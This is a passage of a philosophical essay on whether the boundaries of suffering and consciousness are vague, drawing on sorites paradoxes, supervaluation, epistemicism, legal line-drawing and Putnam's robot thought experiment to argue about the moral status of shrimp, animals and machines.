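Schwitzgebel's positive argument is that scientific theories generally tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information is available in a brain or how flexibly an animal learns. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* applies this to computers too, since an AI system could make information available to only some of its parts. Consciousness might still switch on at an exact point, as water freezes at one. But many properties of water change together when it freezes, which is why you can cut a block out of ice. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence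 that so many things always change together when people fall asleep or go under anaesthetic, or between one species and the next. If consciousness switched on while almost everything else in the brain stayed the same, it would have hardly any effect on what an animal does.

The boundary could also be sharp if consciousness began with a tiny amount, just as having one penny is different from having no money. But it is hard to find an animal with that little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a small grey dot. Ants and snails also sense too much to be good candidates. Chalmers followed this kind of reasoning down to the thermostat, which registers only whether a room is too cold. A sharp line that low would put almost every creature people argue about on the same side.

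A line of this kind would also be a poor guide to how to treat anyone. Two creatures just on either side of it would differ only by a tiny amount of experience, so treating them very differently would invite the same complaint as the Kentucky mortgage tax, even though the line was a fact of nature.

### What a sharp boundary would cost the realist

Schwitzgebel assumes that consciousness arises from ordinary biological or functional processes, and he accepts that someone who is certain there are no borderline cases of consciousness may reject that assumption instead. That option may not help phenomenal realists much. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argued that if the concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of the familiar theories of consciousness are false. According to Dung, the theories ruled out include dualist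 ones, which treat consciousness as something over and above the physical, unless they link it to something in fundamental physics.

Dualists face this difficulty if, for example, they hold that a law of nature produces experience whenever a brain shares information widely enough. "Widely enough" is vague, so the law would give no definite answer for some brains. To avoid this, the law would have to specify an exact amount, perhaps down to the last neural connection. A realist can accept such a law, since physicists also accept constants they can't explain. Nobody would have chosen where the line falls, unlike the conventionalist's line, but its exact place would still be arbitrary, because there would be no reason for it to fall at that connection and not the next.

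Philip Goff also finds borderline experience unacceptable, and concludes that consciousness is everywhere. Schwitzgebel argues that the same problem then arises for combinations of particles. If single electrons are conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons, or every scattered collection of particles, is also a conscious subject. Anyone who says no has to explain which combinations count, and faces the same choice between a sharp boundary and borderline cases.

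The philosopher Michael Tye earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), a blog post about Tye's book of that year. In the book, Tye argues that consciousness must be vague if it depends on physical properties like brain states, but that it can't be, because nobody can conceive of a borderline case. To escape the contradiction, he proposes that all matter has a sharp inner property, called consciousness*, and that an animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way. Whether the arrangement is right can still be indeterminate.

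The last part of Tye's theory matters most for moral status. Although he adds a perfectly sharp property to the basic ingredients of the world, there may still be no definite answer about a particular snail. Schwitzgebel also thinks that adding this property is a serious drawback, and that Tye has made himself more vulnerable to Antony's and Simon's objections by accepting that what we can't conceive of can't be so.

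Borderline cases would not make anyone's own pain less real. In Tomasik's dialogue, the two sides eventually agree that consciousness can have fuzzy boundaries and still be vivid to whoever has it. Similarly, ice and water are clearly different even though nobody can say exactly when melting ice becomes water.

### From moral importance to metaphysics

Some philosophers think that the importance of consciousness is itself evidence about what consciousness is. As Kammerer describes it, *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness* (Cutter 2017) uses series of tiny changes, like removing one hair at a time, to argue that if reductive materialism is true, it is sometimes indeterminate whether consciousness is present. If consciousness determines who has moral status, then moral status would sometimes be indeterminate too. Cutter treats this indeterminacy as a reason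 to reject reductive materialism.

Kammerer agrees that these claims don't fit together, but he keeps materialism and gives up the special moral importance of consciousness. One can also accept that moral status is sometimes indeterminate, and here Kammerer cites a position that Cutter calls "coordinated deflationism". Dung thinks indeterminacy isn't unusual in ethics. Suppose you are obliged to give ten dollars a month to charity but not obliged to give a million. There is probably no exact cent at which the obligation ends, so some amounts will be borderline cases. If obligations have borderline cases, it would be surprising if moral status had none.

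The claim to give up is the one you are least sure of. Cutter's argument will persuade people who are more certain that moral status is always definite than that minds are physical, and it is hard to see where that certainty about moral status would come from. Rejecting reductive materialism also isn't enough for his purpose, because of Antony's point about dualism. Kammerer allows that a realist could maintain that phenomenal properties are always definitely present or definitely absent. That would solve the problem, but the realist would have to defend this further claim.

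### What the concession leaves open

The parity argument is therefore stronger against the realist's boundary than against her reason for caring about pain. She probably can't explain why the boundary falls exactly where it does, if it is sharp at all, but she could still tell the owner of the shrimp farm that he is wrong about his shrimp. In Tomasik's dialogue, the intuitive side makes a version of this point, saying that if minds were basic ingredients of reality, consciousness in others would no longer be "just my interpretation". The reductionist side replies that he will have to think about this more.

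Even if the parity were perfect, and concern for phenomenal pain rested on preference just as much as concern for brain processes does, conventionalists would not have answered the objection. The last of the five steps is that moral status must not rest on preference. If that is true, realists would be in trouble too, but conventionalists would be in as much trouble as before.

Tomasik can escape only by rejecting the last step, which he does. He thinks all ethics comes down to what people decide to care about, and this doesn't weaken his own concern for suffering. It may weaken his case with other people. The owner of the shrimp farm can agree with everything Tomasik says and still decide not to care about shrimp. Tomasik's answers to his friend give the owner no reason to change his mind. Any such reason would have to come from what the owner already accepts about suffering in people and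 dogs.

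## Drawing a line through a vague concept

The owner of the shrimp farm accepts that people and dogs suffer, and conventionalists can reply that this commits him to more than he thinks. A concept can lack an exact boundary and still apply to some things for good reasons. If suffering is such a concept, the owner could be wrong to leave out his shrimp even if nobody can say exactly where the boundary is.

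LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* describes the "line-drawing fallacy", the argument that two kinds of thing don't really differ because nobody can draw a definite line between them. Nobody can say where red ends and orange begins, but a tomato is still a different colour from a carrot. Nearly everyone agrees that the argument is bad, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

### The heap

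The oldest version of the puzzle is the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain can't make the difference. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and after enough steps, neither do a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the reasoning works just as well in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, taking them away one at a time "proves" that a single grain does too.

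The same thing happens with any concept if you can get from a clear case to a clear non-case in steps that seem too small to matter. Suppose, for example, that a series of systems begins with a woman who has broken her leg and ends with a thermostat, and each system differs from the one before by a single connection. No single connection seems to make the difference between suffering and not suffering. By sorites reasoning, we could start with the woman and conclude that the thermostat suffers, or start with the thermostat and conclude that the woman doesn't. So an objector can't argue that the owner's exclusion of shrimp is mere preference just because no exact line separates shrimp from people. By that argument, it would also be mere preference to say that the woman is in pain.

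A few philosophers accept one half of the paradox. Peter Unger concluded that there are no heaps, and that words like "bald" and "rich" apply to nothing. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes a similar argument that there is no generosity or goodness because there are no precise moral properties. People who raise the arbitrariness objection usually don't want to go that far, because they want to protect the moral status of anything that suffers.

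Most philosophers look for the fault in the small steps, and most of them connect it with the borderline cases in the middle of the series. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) offers Picasso as someone clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as someone clearly not. Other men are in between, because the way people use the word doesn't specify a number of hairs, so counting hairs more carefully won't settle whether they are bald. Chin observes that people expect scientists to find out whether octopuses are conscious, but not to settle who is bald. A conventionalist can say that this expectation is partly right, because much about octopus brains is still unknown, and learning some of it may turn a doubtful case into a clear one.

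Some doubtful cases would probably remain. Birch (2022) considers a theory that ties consciousness to activity in the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and especially to certain cells in its fifth layer. Those layers evolved through tiny changes, so some ancestors of mammals probably had a cortex that was neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. Birch expects later theories to have borderline cases too, because brains evolved gradually and vague concepts are therefore the right ones for describing them. He calls this indeterminacy mild, in contrast to the radical kind that arises when rival criteria give different results for whole classes of animals.

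### A hundred systems

Suppose someone ranks a hundred systems by how closely they resemble a human in pain, from system 1 (least similar) to system 100 (most similar). To make "suffering" exact, we choose a number *c* and say that system *n* suffers if *n* is at least *c*. Some choices are plainly wrong. A cutoff of 90 might exclude dogs with broken legs, and a cutoff of 5 might include thermostats. Suppose the clear cases, and people's reasons for caring about them, rule out everything except the whole numbers from 40 to 60. Each of these 21 values gives a *sharpening*, an exact version of the vague concept that respects all its clear cases.

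Kit Fine's 1975 account of vagueness uses a method called *supervaluation*. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. Systems 60 to 100 determinately suffer, because they reach the cut-off wherever it falls between 40 and 60. Systems 1 to 39 determinately don't, and the twenty systems from 40 to 59 are borderline.

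| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true (of 21) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System 75 suffers | 21 | Determinately true |
| System 50 suffers | 11 | Neither |
| System 20 suffers | 0 | Determinately false |
| If system 50 suffers, so does system 51 | 21 | Determinately true |
| If system 50 suffers, so does system 49 | 20 | Neither |
| Whenever a system suffers, so does the one just below it | 0 | Determinately false |

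The last two rows give the supervaluationist's answer to the sorites. To get from system 100 down to system 1, the paradox needs every step of the form "if this one suffers, so does the next one down" to be true. Each step within the band fails on only one sharpening, the one that puts the cut-off at that step, which helps explain why each step looks plausible on its own. But every sharpening makes some step fail, so the general rule that the paradox relies on is false.

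The fourth row is an example of what Fine calls a *penumbral connection*, a truth about how borderline cases relate to each other even though there is no determinate truth about either one alone. If two men are borderline bald, the one with less hair is bald if the other is. Similarly, anyone who counts system 50 as suffering must also count system 51, which is more like a human in pain. There are 1,048,576 ways to classify the twenty borderline systems as suffering or not suffering, but these connections rule out all but 21.

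The objector's claim that only preference can decide where the line goes is therefore false for eighty of the hundred systems. If shrimp are at 70, the owner can't exclude them by choosing a strict criterion, because any criterion that excluded them would also exclude systems that clearly suffer. If they are at 50, he can exclude them, but then he must also exclude everything below 50, including any animal he is fond of.

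He might not mind that. He could look up where shrimp come in the ranking and set *c* at 51 to protect his profits. This would respect all the penumbral connections, but the choice would rest on his preference, which is what the objector complains about. American tax law has a rule against something similar. In his dissent in the Kentucky mortgage case at the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Brandeis quoted an earlier ruling that states may choose whom to tax if they refrain from "clear and hostile discrimination against particular persons or classes". By that standard, a legislature could put the line at 51, since a vague concept can allow several places for it, but it couldn't put the line there in order to keep shrimp out.

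On every sharpening, some system is the lowest that suffers, so supervaluation makes it determinately true that there is a lowest one, even though no particular system is determinately the lowest. Critics say this brings back the sharp boundary that the theory was supposed to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular system to be determinately the lowest. The result is odd but fairly harmless for ethics, since it doesn't give any particular system a special claim or take one away.

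### Why competent speakers stop in different places

People rarely choose a cutoff before they start using a word; they judge cases as they come. Stewart Shapiro holds that a competent speaker can go either way about a borderline case without misusing the word, although what she has just said limits what she can say next. If she has just said that system 50 suffers, she can hardly deny that system 49 does. But if she keeps going down the ranking, she will have to switch at some point. Diana Raffman suggested in 1994 that the switch spreads backwards. A speaker who first denies suffering at system 47 is now inclined to say that 48 and 49 don't suffer either, although she said a moment ago that they did, so she never treats two neighbouring systems differently at the same time.

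Raffman later proposed that a vague word has many permissible stopping places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "old" as applied to ballerinas in 2024. Someone going down a list of ages from 60 to 20 could stop calling them old at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. Raffman says that "32 is old" is true relative to some competent ways of using the word and false relative to others, whereas Fine requires a true sentence to be true on every sharpening. Each way of using the word has a last age to which "old" applies, so the sorites argument fails at some point on each of them.

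If this is right, two people can draw the line at 45 and 55 without either being confused about suffering. But Raffman also says that because a stopping place is arbitrary, it has no legislative force, so nobody makes a mistake by stopping elsewhere. This is awkward for anyone who wants to protect shrimp. If shrimp are at 50, and a campaigner stops at 45 while the owner stops at 55, she can't tell him that he is misusing the word "suffering".

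Asgeirsson reports a related worry about explaining moral vagueness purely in terms of language. If a borderline case is difficult only because a word has no settled meaning, it seems that people could resolve a moral difficulty by deciding to use the word differently, when a real solution should involve reasons. This worry seems right, and it counts against the owner as much as the campaigner. The owner's use of "suffering" may break no rule of English, but that gives him no reason to ignore what happens to his shrimp. If the two of them need a common rule, the case for it must rest on something other than the meaning of the word.

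### Reasons for a line and reasons for its place

In *Which slopes are slippery?*, Williams (1995) distinguishes two kinds of slippery-slope argument. In the first, the objection is to what is at the bottom of the slope. Some people, for example, oppose in vitro fertilisation because they expect it to lead, through longer and longer time limits, to experiments on developed embryos. In the second, the objection is that there is a slope at all, so any stopping point would be arbitrary. The complaint about a chosen boundary for suffering is of the second kind.

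*Living on a Slippery Slope* cites Williams's answer to arguments of this kind, which is simply to draw the line. This is defensible because, as with the speed limit, we can have a reason to draw a line without having a reason to draw it at one exact point. A government that wants to stop farmers from hurting animals has to tell them which animals it means. That is a good reason to settle on some number between 40 and 60, even if nobody can think of a reason to prefer 50 to 51.

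Justice Holmes relied on the same distinction when he compared the Kentucky tax with the line between night and day. He added that a line may be "gradually picked out by successive decisions", so nobody has to choose the whole of it at once. Besides the need for a line, he argued that the loans on either side of it really differed. Large loans on the money market could easily bear a tax that would burden needy people mortgaging their homes, and he accepted the legislature's judgement that a term of five years marked the difference well enough. If the two kinds of loan had not differed, the need to stop somewhere would not have justified taxing either.

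This answers part of the earlier objection that no purpose can guide where to draw a line around suffering, because the line itself determines whose suffering counts. People's reasons for sparing the dog its broken leg don't apply to the thermostat, and they can guide decisions about the animals in between. But those reasons may not narrow the choice as much as the example assumes. If they ruled out only the values below 5 and above 95, the person drawing the line would still have to make nearly every decision.

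Even a well-placed line may move. The law professor Eugene Volokh, on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a zone where a judge can draw a line without most observers complaining. But each decision could become a precedent for the next. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment by Adam Corner and colleagues, who asked people whether a region had enough wild animal species to qualify as an area of outstanding natural beauty. When people who had said no learned that a region with a similar number had received the status, many of them changed their minds. If people treated suffering in the same way, protecting system 50 would become an argument for protecting system 49, and exempting it would be an argument for exempting system 51.

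Williams borrows an example from Nelson Goodman that suggests a remedy. The forger Han van Meegeren sold increasingly bad imitations of Vermeer, and experts accepted them because they compared each new one with a group that included his earlier fakes. The latest forgeries looked awful once people compared them only with real Vermeers. Likewise, someone deciding about a doubtful animal should compare it with humans and dogs in pain, not with the last doubtful animal that was accepted.

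### The edges of the band

The example replaces one sharp line with two. System 60 determinately suffers and system 59 is borderline, but why should the borderline cases begin exactly there? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness illustrates this problem with the example of twilight, which is the borderline between day and night, though it is just as unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluation fails because it can't accommodate higher-order vagueness.

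Supervaluationists define determinate truth as truth on every admissible way of making a vague term precise. If it is vague which ways are admissible, it is also vague what is determinately true, which is a serious problem for a theory of truth. But an objector to conventionalism must also show that unclear boundaries make the whole ranking a matter of preference.

Suppose each edge of the band could move by up to five places. Systems 65 to 100 would still be in on every version and systems 1 to 34 would still be out, so seventy of the hundred verdicts would stay the same. The objector can reply that the five-place limit is also vague, as is any limit on how far it could move, and so on. If each further round let the edges move another five places, no settled verdicts would be left after several more rounds. But if each round added half as much movement as the one before, neither edge would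 ever move more than ten places in total, and every system from 70 up would still be in. Logic doesn't guarantee the second pattern. The reason to reject the first is that it would eventually make it doubtful whether a human in agony suffers, and people are surer that such a human suffers than they are of any theory of vagueness.

One can also drop the band. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a model of the word "tall" in which the threshold varies around an average of 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a man is above the threshold rises gradually with his height. If the threshold for suffering varied around 50 with the same standard deviation, system 50 would pass it half the time, system 55 about 84 per cent of the time and system 60 about 98 per cent. No one would have to defend the edges of a band, but someone would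 have to justify the figures of 50 and 5. Critics of theories that assign numerical degrees of truth object to the same kind of false precision.

### A hidden line

*Epistemicists* think that every vague word has an exact boundary, so talk of bands is a mistake. On their view, one particular grain turns a collection into a heap, and in borderline cases nobody can know which side of the boundary a thing falls on. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, says that the way people use a word determines its boundary, but that the pattern of use is too complicated for anyone to work out where the boundary is. He also argues that to know a shade is blue, rather than guess correctly, you need some margin for error, so that very slightly different shades are blue as well. The last blue shade has no such margin, so nobody could identify it by looking.

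If epistemicists are right, the true cut-off for suffering might be 47. A government that chose 50 would then wrongly exclude three systems, and nobody could ever show that it had. Whether system 47 suffers would be a fact that nobody chooses, which seems to remove the arbitrariness objection, but on Williamson's account that fact depends partly on how people use the word "suffering". If they had used it slightly more freely over the centuries, the boundary might have been at 46. Someone who finds it intolerable for an animal's moral status to depend on human decisions will find it hardly more acceptable for that status to depend on accidents of human speech.

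Epistemicism is also hard to believe about ethics in particular. As Asgeirsson recounts, Russ Shafer-Landau objects that it implies far too many moral truths that nobody could ever know. Shafer-Landau is still a moral realist, and he thinks that real moral properties can have borderline cases in which there is no fact of the matter. Someone who shares his view can accept that moral status has vague limits and still deny that anybody chooses them.

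The disagreement makes some difference to what a careful legislator should do. If there is a hidden line, she risks misclassifying any system in the band, and she could set *c* at 40 to avoid leaving out anything that really suffers. If there isn't, she has no hidden fact to get wrong, and she needs another reason to be generous, such as how small the burden would be. Chin points out that epistemicism, unlike some theories of vagueness, doesn't plainly allow people to stipulate a boundary, although he argues that it can be made consistent with stipulation. An epistemicist legislator still has to put some number in the law, whatever she thinks it represents.

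### One place lower in the ranking

Suppose the legislator picks 50. Systems 49 and 50 are almost identical, but only one of them is protected. The Kentucky company had the same complaint on a smaller scale. It owed $37,610 in tax on $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds, at 20 cents per $100, and would have owed nothing on an exempt loan of the same size. Holmes thought a rule that is right for most cases can survive "a possible exception here and there". That is harder to accept when the exception is an animal that will be boiled alive rather than a company that owes tax.

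Making the law vaguer wouldn't remove the problem. Asgeirsson describes Endicott's example of a law that requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time". Imagine a row of defendants whose cases are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the last. One day can't make a delay unreasonable, but at some point the courts will have to try one defendant and release the next. Endicott thinks we should revise the ideal of a legal system that always treats like cases alike, rather than put an exact number in every law. An exact number can also be arbitrary if it ignores the reasons for having the law.

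The legislator could instead let protection rise gradually across the band. She might weight each borderline system by the share of sharpenings that include it, giving 1/21 to system 40, 11/21 to system 50 and 20/21 to system 59. Neighbouring systems would then differ by at most 1/21. This resembles the graduated tax that the majority in the Kentucky case would have allowed. But the weights are hard to justify as a measure of what the animals are owed. A borderline sufferer like system 50 doesn't necessarily suffer about half as much as a clear one, and its suffering might be severe on the sharpenings that count it as suffering at all.

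Gradual protection makes more sense as a way of deciding what to require of people. Stunning an animal before killing it may cost a farmer very little, so the law could require it for everything from 40 up. A ban on farming the animal takes away his living, so the law could impose one only for systems from 60 up. Each requirement would still apply to one system and not to the one just below it, but no animal would lose all its protection for being one place lower in the ranking.

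## What consistency rules out

The ranking of a hundred systems depended on people agreeing about what makes one system more like a human in pain than another. The owner of the shrimp farm might disagree and rank shrimp near the bottom because they live in water, or because he sells them. Conventionalists can reply that he isn't free to do this, because what he says about shrimp has to fit everything else he believes about suffering.

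In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About*, Tomasik says that people could in principle choose to care about anything, but most feel obliged to put "regularity conditions" on their concern, so that things that differ only trivially get similar amounts of it. He has also said that some definitions of consciousness are better than others, and that a good one brings together our feelings of empathy, our principles of non-discrimination and our understanding of cognitive science. He left the list open-ended, but it can be spelled out as five constraints.

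### Five constraints

The simplest consistency requirement is to treat like cases alike. If two shrimp have the same nervous system and behavior, the owner can't say that only one of them suffers, and he can't change his verdict from one week to the next without a reason. Tomasik objects to "gerrymandering" minds. The word usually refers to drawing electoral districts in odd shapes to get a particular result, and the equivalent here is adding an exception to a criterion to exclude the animals somebody wants to eat.

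A criterion also has to classify the clear cases correctly. A man screaming with a broken leg suffers and a stone doesn't, and a definition that implied otherwise would not define suffering. We recognize most of these cases through empathy, but empathy sometimes misleads us. Tomasik points out that people recoil when someone stabs a lifelike doll, and feel little for animals they find ugly. Muehlhauser, in his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, describes a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant", and he first thought that a conscious animal would be writhing. Then it occurred to him that a crab in agony might look like this, so the crab is not a clear case either way.

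Reasons have to apply generally, so someone who says that shrimp don't suffer because they lack some ability must say the same about everything else that lacks it. The same requirement applies to criteria that are too generous. One such criterion counts a system as sentient if it reflects on its own mood. Tomasik writes a short piece of code in which an object checks whether its mood is set to "happy" or "sad" and smiles or cries accordingly. He says that if this is enough for self-reflection, something similar happens whenever a thing sinks or floats according to its own density. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say what else sentience requires.

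The criterion must also fit what is known about brains and programs. Suppose the owner says that only animals with a cerebral cortex can suffer, because the cortex does the brain's high-level analysis. Tomasik quotes the biologist D. M. Broom, who says that birds, fish and octopuses do comparable analysis in other parts of the brain. The owner's reason therefore doesn't support his criterion. If he keeps the reason, he has to find out whether some part of a shrimp's nervous system also does this kind of analysis.

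Facts about software limit the choice in the same way. Muehlhauser wrote a four-line program that keeps adding one to a variable called "my_pain" and prints the total as its current level of pain. He then replaced "pain" with "pleasure". Apart from the words on the screen, the two programs run identically, so anyone who pitied the first and was glad for the second would be reacting to a label. He also discusses a program that uses a simple search method to play the video game Mario. It dodges bullets, avoids pits and picks a route through each level, and a spectator might well say that it wants to reach the end. Muehlhauser suspects that people who study the search method will conclude, as he does, that the program feels nothing.

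These four constraints can conflict. If a principle that seems right implies that thermostats suffer, either the principle or the judgement that they don't has to change. The fifth constraint is to keep adjusting general principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people have reached it when they are no longer inclined to revise anything.

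Philosophers disagree about which opinions people may start from in this process. David Lewis thought they could start from any they hold. The mainstream view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows John Rawls and admits only "considered judgements", which people make in conditions unlikely to distort their moral sense. The owner's opinion about shrimp would probably not qualify, because he loses money if he is wrong.

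Muehlhauser treats his moral intuitions as a scientist treats noisy measurements. He assumes they come partly from his principles and partly from errors, such as an inborn disgust at spiders, so he doesn't try to find a principle that fits all of them. Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends alternating between thinking of an animal as physical machinery and imagining being in its place. Thinking of it as machinery corrects superficial impressions, such as that a blinking doll is more conscious than a fruit fly, which has 100,000 neurons. But people who only think this way may start to value whatever is most intricate or beautiful.

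### Putnam's robots

In *Robots*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) gave an early example of a choice that consistency can guide. He imagined a robot called Oscar, whose internal states are related to each other, to his senses and to his behaviour in the same way as a human's psychological states are. Oscar can learn and make up his own jokes. Putnam asked whether Oscar is conscious.

Putnam thought the usual arguments on both sides were bad. Some people say that a robot only plays back its designer's wit, as a phonograph plays music, but the designer of the robot Oscar has no idea what jokes Oscar will make. Others say that a robot can't be conscious because someone designed it and could predict everything it does. Putnam replied that humans might one day discover the same about themselves, and this wouldn't show that they had never been conscious.

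The materialist argument in Oscar's favor also failed to settle the question. Suppose humans are in one physical state whenever they see red, and Oscar is in another whenever he "sees red". A materialist who says seeing red is a physical state still has to choose between the human state and the broader state of being in either one. Putnam complained that materialists had told him nothing that would help him choose.

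He then imagined robots like Oscar building robots of their own. A robot philosopher knows how these new machines work, physically and psychologically, but wonders whether they have sensations. Putnam thought an outsider could see that the philosopher had nothing left to discover, and that humans are in the same position with Oscar. He concluded that the question of whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of their linguistic community. Once they have, they can find out whether a particular robot is conscious just as they find out about each other. This is very close to conventionalism, although Putnam was not a materialist.

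Putnam said that whether robots are conscious calls for a decision, and he preferred to extend the concept of consciousness to them. Discriminating between beings according to the "softness" or "hardness" of their parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating between humans by skin colour. This reason came from a judgement about humans that he expected his readers to share already, not from a new discovery about the robot Oscar.

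*Mere Robots and Others*, the reply printed after Putnam's paper, complains that he is "too ready to give robots the vote". The commentator thinks the idea of a robot with the same psychology as humans assumes a good deal about humans that is doubtful, or at least not obviously true. He also suspects that people might "helplessly" accept an incessantly talking robot as one of them, which would hardly be a reasoned decision. *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* objects that the argument from discrimination makes the category of conscious things too broad to be meaningful. The argument would do that if it covered every machine, but Putnam is discussing robots with the same psychology as humans, which thermostats and the Mario program lack.

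### Sorting five systems

A small example shows how much consistency can rule out. Suppose two features seem related to suffering. A system has feature X if damage sends a signal throughout it and interrupts whatever else it was doing. It has feature Y if it keeps track of its own states.

We have five systems to sort. P has both X and Y, Q has only X, R has only Y, and S has neither. Q\* works exactly as Q does but is made of silicon. P could be a human, Q a simple animal, R a program that monitors itself but has nothing to avoid, and S a stone.

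Each of the five systems either counts as sentient or doesn't, so there are 32 ways to sort them. P clearly counts and S clearly doesn't, which leaves three systems and eight ways to sort them. If Q and Q\* are alike in everything that matters, they must get the same verdict, which leaves two decisions and four ways to sort the systems.

| Rule | Counts as sentient | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
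| X and Y are both necessary | P | Q, Q\*, R, S |
| X is necessary and sufficient | P, Q, Q\* | R, S |
| Y is necessary and sufficient | P, R | Q, Q\*, S |
| Either X or Y is sufficient | P, Q, Q\*, R | S |

Consistency rules out 28 of the 32 options. Someone who adopts any of the remaining four can state it as a rule and apply it to new systems without making exceptions, but the consistency constraints don't determine which of the four to adopt.

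More facts might help. If researchers found that nothing can have Y without X, R could not exist, and the only remaining question would be whether X is enough without Y. Reflection on familiar cases might help too. Muehlhauser once injured his ankle while playing sport and didn't notice for about five seconds, although he suspects he was already favouring it. He cares about the pain that followed, but he isn't sure he cares about whatever his nervous system was doing before it. This might suggest that reacting to damage isn't enough and that Y is also necessary. However, it might only show that the signal hadn't yet spread far enough for him to have X.

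Baumberger and Brun quote Lewis's remark that philosophers' common task is to find out "what equilibria there are that can withstand examination". The plural matters because two people could revise their views with equal care and still settle on different rules in the table, and a coherent person with very strange values might settle on a rule that isn't in it.

### The problem of relevance

The step from eight options to four is the most open to challenge. It treats Q and Q\* as alike, although one is silicon and the other is living. Someone who believes that only living things can feel will say this difference matters most. Without that step, all eight options remain. Two of them include the silicon system and exclude the living one, which hardly anyone would defend. Another two do the reverse, and many people would defend those, although Putnam's comparison with skin colour was supposed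 to rule them out.

Putnam had heard the philosopher Paul Ziff argue for treating robots differently. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to consist of gears and miniature furnaces, people call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concluded that a thing's structure determines whether it is alive, and that nothing can be conscious without being alive. Putnam replied that structure matters so much with plants because they don't do much. With something that acts like an animal, he thought it natural to give more weight to how its behaviour is organised.

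This is plausible, but it is already a judgement about which differences are relevant. The comparison with skin colour can't establish it, because the comparison persuades only those who already think that being made of metal is as superficial as having dark skin. Putnam said that because the criteria conflict, some people find it obvious that the robot is a machine, while others find it equally obvious that it is artificial life.

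The law professor Westen argues that the principle of treating likes alike is empty, because people need other values to tell which cases are alike, and once they have those values the principle adds nothing. No two of the five systems are exactly the same, so if any difference may count, all 32 options treat like cases alike, even those that include the stone and exclude the human. The owner could likewise say that his shrimp are unlike all other animals because they belong to him.

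*In Defense of Equality*, a reply to Westen, argues that this proves only that equality is not enough by itself. Under the principle, it still matters when people are treated differently. That seems right, so anyone who separates Q from Q\* has to name a difference and explain why it counts. But we can't tell from the principle which explanations are good enough.

Tomasik illustrates the same gap with an invented formula for how a brain might judge whether something is conscious. It gives 2 points for being human, 1.5 for having desires, 0.7 for having eyes and 0.5 for being able to scream, among other things. He doesn't defend these numbers, and says his essay is about which features belong in the formula and how much weight they deserve. People could apply any such formula consistently, even one that gave 100 points for being made of flesh.

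An objector can therefore ask where judgements of relevance come from. If they come from the chooser, the line still seems arbitrary in the sense that it rests on mere preference, in this case a preference about which features count. The owner could say that he prefers to count only features that shrimp happen to lack, rather than that he prefers to leave out shrimp, and then apply that preference consistently.

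### Reasons for and against relevance

The best answer to the arbitrariness objection is that reasons can support or undermine a judgement about what is morally relevant. Suppose someone says that flesh matters because a living body can be damaged and die, so it has something to lose. This is a serious reason, but it also applies to a silicon machine that has to keep repairing itself to survive. It therefore supports caring about whether a system has to keep itself going, whatever the system is made of.

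Someone else might say that neurons do something chips can't do. This factual claim could be true, and here too the relevant difference would be in how the systems work. Tomasik accepts that if consciousness depended on continuous physical processes, treating digital minds differently might be legitimate. He sees no clear evidence that it does, and adds that engineers might build continuous processes into artificial computers.

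He also uses a thought experiment from Chalmers in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. She thinks and behaves as before, and when she wakes up she can't tell which kind of neurons she has. Anyone who thinks the material matters has to explain why her pain should now matter less, even though she still complains about her back and avoids whatever makes it worse. That question is just as hard if the surgeons replace all the neurons at once, so the argument, unlike a sorites, doesn't rely on small steps.

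Tomasik later became less satisfied with the claim that the patient couldn't tell the difference, because it assumes that we already know what counts as her. He considers a giant lookup table, a machine that chooses each response from a list prepared in advance. Its response would also be that it couldn't tell itself apart from her, but Tomasik thinks it probably isn't conscious, because it doesn't do the processing that leads a person to an answer. In their Open Philanthropy conversation, Muehlhauser took a similar view and said that what matters is which operations a system performs. Both therefore treat differences in how a system works as relevant, but not differences in what it is made of. This is still a judgement, but they can defend it by pointing to the processing that the patient does and the lookup table doesn't.

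A broader principle can offer support by explaining many separate judgements. A. Y. Lee describes Peter Singer's argument that discrimination by species is like discrimination by race or sex. Traits that vary between species may matter morally, but it doesn't matter which kind of creature has them. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status, so a being's underlying architecture matters only if it affects those properties. This principle implies that racism and sexism are wrong and that being made of silicon is irrelevant in itself.

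Fitting the agreed cases doesn't prove the principle, however. A critic could propose that psychological and social properties are relevant only in living things. That would also rule out racism and sexism, and the two principles differ only on beings like Oscar. But the critic's principle needs an extra condition, and the case of the patient whose neurons are replaced makes that condition hard to justify.

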